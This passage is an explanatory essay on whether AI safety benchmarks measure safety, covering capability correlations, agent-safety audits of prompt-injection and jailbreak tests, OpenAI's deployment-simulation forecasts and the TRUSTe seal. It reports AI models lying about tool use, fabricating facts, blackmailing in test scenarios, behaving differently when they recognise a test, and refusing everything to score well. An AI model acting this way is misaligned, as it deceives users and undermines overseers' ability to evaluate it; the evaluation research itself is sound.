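Here zᵢⱼ is model i's standardised score on test j, and wⱼ is that test's weight. The capability score captured 70.8% of the variation between the chat models. The last step was to compute the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark oriented so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
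|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Supervising AI on expert questions | 0.78 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
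| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Judged by correlation, TruthfulQA measured capability as well as most capability tests, which had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.815.

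Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. That proportion depends on what they counted as a safety benchmark. They included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers use in experiments on supervising AI, but few buyers would see a high score on it as a sign of safety. The results for individual benchmarks are therefore more useful than the overall proportion.

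The same paper shows how a scoring rule can make a safety test partly measure capability. A model is well calibrated if, when it states 70% confidence, it is right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, because the score includes a term, p(1 − p), that shrinks as accuracy p rises. Across chat models, calibration had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, but only 0.20 when measured without that term.

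### Later tests of the charge

Several of the same researchers later built a test that measures the two properties separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as a match between a model's belief and the truth, and honesty as a match between its belief and its statement. The researchers first put a model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as drafting a press statement. They then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believes, and count a lie if the first statement contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

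A model therefore can't raise its honesty score just by knowing more facts, as it can on TruthfulQA. But a correlation of −0.60 means the score still isn't independent of how strong the model is. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and a model with no consistent belief on a question can't be counted as lying about it. This rule could favour weaker models and explain part of the negative correlation.

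*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models will use dangerous tools when they have the chance. Its safety score was almost unrelated to a widely used rating of general quality based on users' votes, with a correlation of about 0.10. The original criticism is therefore better supported for tests of what a model knows or understands than for tests of what it does. Ren and colleagues had suggested this distinction themselves, but warned that only measurement could settle any particular case.

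### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

The newest safety benchmarks test AI agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out multi-step tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one of these benchmarks in place of another. They ran four of the benchmarks, with the official code and scoring, on up to 22 models that nine companies released in 2024 and 2025.

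| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Models with usable results |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Label 571 records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Ignore an attacker's instructions hidden in a tool's output | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Decline 44 harmful tasks of several steps | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Ignore hidden instructions while working in a simulated office | 5 |

The measure of general knowledge was the average of each model's standardised scores on 500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 198 from GPQA. AgentDojo had results for too few models to support any conclusion, which left three benchmarks to compare.

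### A high score for a constant answer

R-Judge's headline result is an F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of the unsafe records that the model catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Now take a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything, and let π be the share of records that are unsafe. The program catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. It labels all the records unsafe and a share π of them are, so its precision is π. Substituting gives

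F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record as safe, so a model that misses some unsafe records can score lower than one that labels every record unsafe. Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the share of unsafe records caught and the share of safe records recognised. A model that labels every record unsafe catches all of the unsafe records but recognises none of the safe ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

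The choice of metric changes how two of the real models compare. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.702. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B recognised 4% of them and had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, so it was calling almost everything unsafe, but its proportions also imply an F1 of about 0.70.

The constant answer scores higher on a test with more unsafe items. When the share of unsafe items, π, is 0.9, it scores 0.947. On a benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Anyone can calculate the constant-answer score from the test's answer key without running a model. A published result that doesn't clearly beat that score is weak evidence of judgement.

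Balanced accuracy still reflects general ability. On R-Judge, it correlated with MMLU scores at 0.71, while the share of safe records recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. Whether R-Judge appears to track capability therefore depends on which metric a developer reports.

### Three benchmarks, three rankings

Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and the three benchmarks ranked them differently. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

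| Model | R-Judge (safe records recognised) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Llama-3.1-8B came first of the 18 models on AgentHarm, last on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent. GPT-4.1-nano came first on InjecAgent and in the lower half on AgentHarm. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of items. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into random halves, the halves agreed closely, with a reliability of at least 0.96 after the standard correction for length. All three benchmarks would do well by the standard of the first view, since each separates the models consistently.

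*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 12 models and four benchmarks. Kendall's W, which measures overall agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10.

Spotting danger in a record, ignoring a planted instruction and declining a harmful task are different skills, and a model can have one without the others. No single score therefore works as a general ranking of agents by safety, though neither result shows that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

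Llama's first place on AgentHarm also may not reflect safety. The benchmark measures how much of a harmful task the model completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. A weak model can therefore look safe, which is the opposite of the problem with TruthfulQA. Buyers could check for this if benchmarks also reported how well the agent does useful work, but 24 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued report only safety.

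### A trade-off that disappeared

Early in the audit, with only seven models tested, the correlation between the share of safe records recognised in R-Judge and AgentHarm safety was −0.64. Models that refused harmful tasks seemed more likely to mistake safe records for unsafe ones. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

Small samples easily produce such results. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, their correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between R-Judge and MMLU also shrank, from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in 20.

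An investigator who has tested half a dozen systems can therefore find what looks like proof that a safety score really measures capability, or that it falls as capability rises, when the two are unrelated. The larger sample doesn't prove that they are unrelated, either. Leaving out one developer's models at a time changed the figure from +0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39. Models from the same developer share data and training methods, so 18 models from eight developers provide less information than 18 independent observations would.

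### Where two tests did agree

The audit also found one strong sign of convergent validity. Wang and colleagues gave the models 50 forbidden requests from a separate test, StrongREJECT, each wrapped in three published jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. To remove the influence of general knowledge, they ranked the models on AgentHarm, jailbreak safety and knowledge, used the knowledge ranks to predict the other two, and correlated the two sets of prediction errors. This adjusted correlation was +0.72 across 19 models. Random shuffling would produce a correlation this strong about once in 2,000 times.

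Models that carry out few harmful tasks as agents also tend to resist jailbreaks in conversation, and general knowledge doesn't explain the link. Blanket refusal probably doesn't either, because AgentHarm scores were unrelated to how often models refused harmless requests that looked dangerous. The credit for failed attempts also doesn't seem to matter much here, because the correlation was still +0.67 when a plain refusal rate replaced the AgentHarm score.

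The size of the correlation is much less certain than its sign. Resampling whole developers instead of single models gave a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would fall to +0.46 and the interval would include zero. Both tests use OpenAI models as graders, though switching the jailbreak grader to a Google model hardly changed the scores.

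The agreement is also narrow, since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests and ought to agree. AgentHarm had an adjusted correlation of only +0.13 with a different behaviour, whether a model avoids blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios where these would serve its goals. A good AgentHarm score is evidence about how a model responds to harmful requests, but the audit gives little reason to treat it as evidence about whether the model will misbehave on its own initiative.

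### How often benchmark makers check

Benchmark makers seldom publish this kind of evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences, each presenting a language-model benchmark. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often including definitions of safety-related terms such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted fairly light evidence, such as an argument that the design captured what users want. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of its kind, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

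Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks.

| Feature | Benchmarks, of 210 |
|---|---|
| Test only risks that the makers defined in advance | 170 |
| Rely mainly on a pass-or-fail result | 166 |
| Use single exchanges, not conversations | 143 |
| Base definitions or measures on an established framework or standard | 79 |
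| Distinguish degrees of harm | 36 |

Yu and colleagues describe many safety scores as a proxy of a proxy. Test makers first replace an abstract idea such as harm with a set of prompts, then replace the model's responses with a number. Each step can lose part of the original meaning. For example, cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 may not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

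The researchers regard their counts as indicative, and in the other review, two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The counts also cover only what makers reported. A benchmark with no published evidence of validity may still measure what it claims to, but a buyer can't tell whether it does.

### When capability and safety rise together

Defenders of the criticized benchmarks can reasonably reply that a more capable model may be safer in some respects, because it understands instructions better and makes fewer dangerous mistakes. A valid test of safety in those respects would then correlate strongly with capability, and the correlation would not be a flaw in the test.

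*Safetywashing* partly concedes this. It accepts that a benchmark can measure a real safety property and still track capability, and it advises safety researchers to work on other problems, since the one measured by such a benchmark will probably shrink as models improve. It is mainly about who deserves credit for progress. A buyer cares whether the score helps to tell safe models from unsafe ones, and a score can do that without reflecting any special effort on safety.

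Suppose that 50 of the 100 systems from the earlier example are strong models and 50 are weak ones, and that safety and strength go together:

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 48 | 32 |
| Unsafe | 2 | 18 |

In the same example, a knowledge exam that every strong model passes and every weak one fails would pass 60% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones. Its likelihood ratio would be 6, nearly twice that of the early safety test, even though none of its questions concern safety. But it wouldn't help a buyer tell which strong models are safe, because they all pass, including the two unsafe ones. A safety test is worth having in addition to a capability ranking only if it separates safe from unsafe models of similar ability.

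A safety test can find large differences between models with similar knowledge. From an enlarged sample of about 40 models, Wang and colleagues compared how three with similar knowledge scores behaved in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. On a scale where 1 means no misbehaviour, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

The link between capability and safety can also change with the models tested. In the original 21 models, more knowledgeable ones did worse on these scenarios (a correlation of −0.44), but in the enlarged sample the correlation was −0.16. Both estimates are too imprecise to show a real change, but they make it risky to assume that capability will remain a proxy for safety in new models.

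A raw correlation may also come from something other than capability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where general-knowledge scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.47 across the 100 combinations. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average. A model that was unusually competent in a particular language was no safer in that language. Because the subtraction removes the overall differences between models, it can't show whether the more capable models were safer in general.

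For some dangers, a valid test should correlate strongly with capability. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons, which is part of general knowledge. Its correlation with capability is −0.88 because more capable models know more dangerous things. Adjusting WMDP scores for capability would remove much of the danger the test is meant to measure. Similarly, if better understanding makes a model safer, adjusting for capability removes some real safety from its score. A low correlation is little evidence that a test measures safety, since random scores would also be unrelated to capability.

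## Third view: the signal must predict how systems behave in use

Comparing tests with one another can't show whether any of them predicts what a system will do after release. On the third view, all that matters about a safety signal is whether systems with better results later behave better. Psychologists call this predictive validity. An employer can judge an aptitude test by whether high scorers do the job well, and a lender can judge credit ratings by whether low-rated borrowers default more often.

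The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites one study in which error-prone models had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable models, and a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use. The medical finding is weaker evidence, because models with high scores can make mistakes and still make fewer than models with low scores.

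Most benchmarks don't come with predictions that anyone could check. A score of 92 on a harassment test isn't an estimate of how often users will encounter harassment, and Yu and colleagues found that scoring schemes rarely specify what real-world quantity a score approximates. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found a gap between how useful benchmarks are meant to be and how useful they are in practice for evaluating deployed systems. Five interviews are too few to show how widespread that opinion is. To find out whether a test predicts anything, someone has to use its results to forecast, before release, how often a behavior will occur, and then count how often it occurs in use.

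### How OpenAI tested its own tests

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways of forecasting how a new model would behave. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026.

Challenging Prompts is a set of tests built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the company uses these tests for its system cards and launch decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates are not representative of average use, but a reader might still expect a model that does better on the tests to misbehave less.

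The other method, deployment simulation, replays ordinary conversations. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

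The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before any of them looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

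### Seven out of thirteen

The main comparison covers misbehaviours whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts, which is close to chance.

The 54% and 92% are 7 and 12 correct predictions out of 13. Only nine categories had a Challenging Prompts test, and the 13 cases come from three successive model changes. Only four of the cases are from GPT-5.4, the one release with blinded forecasts. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and Challenging Prompts predicted two. The researchers' Alignment Forum post, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the 92% and 54% to the GPT-5.4 study, but the paper's table pools all three changes.

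With 13 cases, a test that is right 70% of the time in the long run would do this badly about one time in six. The simulation's lead is also uncertain. In five cases the simulation was right and Challenging Prompts was wrong, and the reverse never happened, but three of those five cases concern the same category, extremism. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

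The extremism cases do show one way a test can lose its predictive power. Extremist content became nearly 18 times as common between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, then fell, then rose again with GPT-5.4. Challenging Prompts recorded 0% unsafe replies for all four models, so it predicted no change each time. A saturated test can't detect a rise that happens outside its questions. Without the three ties, Challenging Prompts was right in seven of ten cases, which is better than chance but below the simulation's nine.

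### The baseline of no change

The researchers also compared the simulation with a forecast that takes no work at all: every misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as it was in the old one. The simulation came closer for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score for each category was

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of bad replies among N graded ones. The loss is lowest when the forecast equals the real rate. An error of a given proportion costs about 100 times as much for a misbehaviour that occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times, so a few common faults largely decide the average.

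The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories.

| Misbehaviour | "No change" (GPT-5.2's real rate) | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
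| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |

The simulation was most accurate for lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast a steep fall, but the rate rose to 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they expect to be able to reduce.

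Forecasts based on Challenging Prompts did worse. The researchers made them by fitting a line for each category relating test results to real rates in the three earlier releases. By the paper's figures, these forecasts beat "no change" in only four of the nine categories and had a higher total loss, while the simulation beat "no change" in seven. Three releases are very few to fit a line to, and OpenAI built the tests to stress models, not to estimate frequencies. The tests may still be good at exposing weaknesses, but their results do little to help a reader judge whether the next model will misbehave more often than the last.

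Any safety signal should predict a new model's behavior better than simply assuming it will behave like the last one, since anyone who knows the last model's record can do that without a test. In Bayesian terms, the old model's record sets the prior odds, and the test is useful only if it improves on them. A weather forecaster who did no better than predicting that tomorrow will be like today would be of no use, even though the forecasts would be right on most days.

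Without this baseline, a forecast can look much more impressive than it is. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, on a logarithmic scale. But some misbehaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change".

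Williams and colleagues reply that large changes matter most for a launch decision. Where GPT-5.4's rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer than a forecast of "no change" in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 elsewhere. Prioritizing large changes is reasonable, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and a "no change" forecast is bound to do badly on cases chosen because something changed. False alarms and false comfort matter too. The simulation forecast that harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking would each fall by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2's real rates, but all three rose.

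The simulation is better at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall than at predicting the rate itself, probably because the direction forecasts compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. A bias that affects both simulations equally cancels out.

### Whether models notice the test

A test may fail to predict behaviour because the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently. One study measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 by showing separate copies of the model finished transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

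They also searched the model's written reasoning. In two groups of tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 stated that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2% of samples from one group and 26.8% from the other, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how it would be graded or overseen in 62% and 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In replayed conversations, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

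Evaluation awareness is unlikely to explain the poor record of Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations. The figures are a warning about artificial tests, where a good result may reflect only how the model behaves when it detects that it is being tested.

Models may start to notice that replayed tasks are a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI's employees. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that the original traffic came from a mix of models, so the 0.76% is not directly comparable. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out tasks where either model had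 shown awareness, though this removes only awareness that a model puts into words. The card still lists the Challenging Prompts results first among its safety evaluations.

### What counts as behaviour in use

The study measures outcomes by an AI grader's verdict on a single reply, not by whether anyone came to harm. It uses the same grader before and after release, so if the grader misses a kind of deception, it will miss it both times and the forecast will look accurate.

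Real behaviour also changes over time. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Ordinary conversations contain few disasters, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Rarer failures need far more observations or a different kind of test.

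The study compares successive models from one developer, while a buyer usually wants to compare developers. Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tried this and correctly identified the better of two OpenAI models 63.9% of the time. Their predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. An outside examiner could therefore make rough forecasts for any company's model, but would need that company's help to check them.

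### A certificate put to the same test

In the early 2000s, websites could pay the certifier TRUSTe for a privacy seal to display on their registration and checkout pages. The US Federal Trade Commission had endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to regulation. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

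He took about 529,000 of the most visited sites from a list supplied by a large American internet provider. He used SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically, as an outside measure of trustworthiness. The software entered a new address in each email form and counted the messages that address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

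| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Of the 924 certified sites, 50 were untrustworthy. If the seal had carried no information, about 23 would have been, the same share as elsewhere. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so its likelihood ratio was about 0.45. The signal was reversed, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site less, but only slightly, because nearly 95% of certified sites were still trustworthy.

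Popular or commercial sites might differ from others in ways unrelated to the seal. Edelman adjusted for traffic and for whether the address ended in .com or .org, and the association remained negative and statistically significant. He also considered whether certified sites failed more often because they had more features to test. Among sites with email forms or downloads, the association was about a third weaker but still significant. The kind of site that applied for the seal therefore probably explains some of the gap between 5.4% and 2.5%.

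The study measured behaviour at about the time the sites held the seal, so it is not strictly a test of prediction. But a visitor deciding whether to give a site an email address needed to know how the site behaved at that time, and sites with the seal tended to behave worse than sites without it.

### How a seal comes to attract the wrong sites

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, because the sites with the most to hide had the most reason to buy the seal. Suppose the seal costs $8,000 a year, close to TRUSTe's top fee. A famous shop whose customers already trust it might gain $5,000 in sales from the seal, while an unknown site that makes money from its users' email addresses gains $20,000, so only the unknown site buys it. In Spence's model, education separated applicants because it was easier for strong applicants to get. Here the fee is the same for both sites and the worse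 one gains more, so the seal marks the worse site unless the certifier's checks keep that site out.

TRUSTe's checks were light, according to Edelman. The company relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and on users' complaints, and it had revoked two certificates in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a site to change anything. It also earned a fee for every site it certified.

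Edelman suggests that some visitors were slow to learn that the seal was worthless, so the good reputation of TRUSTe's first members, which included large and respected companies, helped later and worse ones. If he is right, the membership should have become less trustworthy over time. The share of untrustworthy members did rise, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% presumably because it covers all 1,554 members, not just those among the most visited sites.) But Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years and assumed that they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them, so the trend is consistent with his explanation but doesn't prove it.

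By contrast, only three of the 287 sites with a rival seal, BBBOnLine's, were untrustworthy (1.0%, compared with 2.5% of the rest). About seven would have been expected by chance, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the paper's table shows a negative association between this seal and trustworthiness, which also isn't significant. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, a business association. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants. Stricter checks may have prevented adverse selection, but few sites held the certificate.

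### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, stating that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before it was certified.

Both statements can be true of a reversed seal. If the 924 certified sites were the 88% of applicants that succeeded, about 1,050 sites applied and TRUSTe turned away 126. If all 126 were untrustworthy, the review would have cut the untrustworthy share from 17% of applicants to 5.4% of certified sites, but the certified sites would still be worse than the web as a whole. Visitors needed to know how certified sites compared with other sites, and a refusal rate doesn't measure that.

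TRUSTe had a better argument against judging its seal by SiteAdvisor's ratings. The seal certified that a site followed its stated privacy policy and gave users notice and choice, and SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. Edelman's own comparison of the rules confirms that TRUSTe didn't limit how much email a site could send or forbid bundled adware, so a site could meet every requirement and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. His study shows that the seal failed as a sign of general good conduct, which is how he thinks most visitors read it. The study leaves open whether members followed their privacy policies, but he cites an earlier one that scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' policies allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites, so the seal may have been a poor sign of privacy protection too.

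TRUSTe also complained that SiteAdvisor tended to wrongly call sites untrustworthy. If it made that mistake equally often with all sites, the gap between certified and uncertified sites would have narrowed. Such mistakes could have created the gap only if SiteAdvisor made them more often with certified sites.

TRUSTe responded about four certified sites that Edelman had named as untrustworthy. It said that two had left the programme, one was due for further review, and one, FunWebProducts, had never held the seal and was on the membership list because of a database error. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the list had included at least six nearly identical sites from the same owner. If all seven were listed by mistake and were among the 50 certified sites counted as untrustworthy, removing them would lower the untrustworthy share of certified sites to 4.7%,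 still nearly twice the share among other sites.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed in both the paper and the post. The company sold a competing way to judge websites and stood to gain if people lost faith in seals. That is a reason to repeat the study with someone else's data, especially since it relies on SiteAdvisor's ratings throughout. But his tie to the company doesn't explain why SiteAdvisor would have rated TRUSTe's members more harshly than BBBOnLine's.

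### The missing study of AI incidents

No published study appears to have linked safety scores or certificates for general-purpose AI to later incidents, as Edelman did for websites. OpenAI's study comes closest for scores, but it tracks graded replies rather than incidents, and only in one company's products. There is no comparable evidence for or against AI management certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001.

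Medicine offers a partial substitute, because American regulators record recalls. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 approved devices had been recalled, typically a little over a year after approval. Developers had reported a clinical performance study for 13 of the 43. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that about half of approved devices had such a study. These figures imply recall rates of roughly 3% for devices with a reported study and 7% for those without. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined the same association in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

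The comparison is crude because the devices differ in type and in how long they have been on sale. It also concerns the evidence behind an approval, not the approval itself. All 903 devices had passed, and nobody can observe how rejected devices would have performed in hospitals. A study of AI models would have the same gap if developers held back the models that failed their tests.

For general-purpose AI, data on both safety scores and harm in use are limited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes developers' reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks as sparse. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but incident counts can't be compared with safety scores unless we know how much people use each system. A model with ten times as many users as its rival and half as many incidents per user would still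 cause five times as many incidents.

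## Fourth view: the way the result was produced must be sound

People who hold the fourth view judge a result by how it was produced, which an investigator can examine even without records of how the system behaves in use. They reject the result if the model had already learned the answers, if it behaved differently because it recognised a test, or if an auditor recorded a finding without doing the work. A model that memorised the answers can get the same 96% as one that worked them out, so investigators look for traces that a sound procedure would not leave.

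### Contamination and the fresh twin

A test is contaminated if the model's training data included the test items or close variants of them. Such a model may refuse 400 safety-test requests in their published wording, then comply when a user rephrases them.

To detect this, an examiner writes a second, private set of items that matches the public set in subject, difficulty and style, and gives the model both. The only systematic difference should then be whether the model could have seen the items before. A general tendency to refuse dangerous requests raises both scores equally, but memory of particular prompts raises only the public score, so a gap between the two is evidence of memorisation.

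Suppose a model scores 96% on 400 public items and 88% on 400 fresh ones. The standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so a gap of eight points is very unlikely to be chance. The fresh items might simply be harder, though. Models trained before the public test came out offer a check, because they can't have seen either set. If they score 85% and 83%, difficulty explains roughly two of the eight points, and about six remain:

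excess gap = (public − fresh) for the suspect model − (public − fresh) for the older models

The best-known use of a twin comes from mathematics. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,200 new problems, commissioned to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading models showed little or no gap. Contamination therefore has to be measured for each model, because it can't be reliably inferred from a test's age or fame.

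Developers have good reason to train models to refuse known attacks, so exposure to a safety test's prompts is not a fault in itself. A model that learns the general lesson will also refuse new requests, but one that learns only to refuse the known prompts can pass the test and still be unsafe. In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, if every developer trained on the public prompts, the early test's pass rates might rise from 95% to 97% for safe systems and from 30% to 90% for unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass would then fall from 3.2 to about 1.1, even though every system's score had improved. A matching test with new prompts would still pass 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones.

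A small gap is weaker evidence than a large one. If a model scores 99% on both sets, there is little room for a gap to appear. The twin may also contain stock phrasings that are common in safety training data, in which case it is contaminated too. MLCommons plans to offer both practice and official tests, which would allow a similar comparison if the official prompts stay secret.

### When a model recognises the test

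New questions don't help if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because it may recognise the new test too. OpenAI's replayed conversations avoid this problem by closely resembling real use. Another approach is to keep the request the same and change only the signs that it is part of a test.

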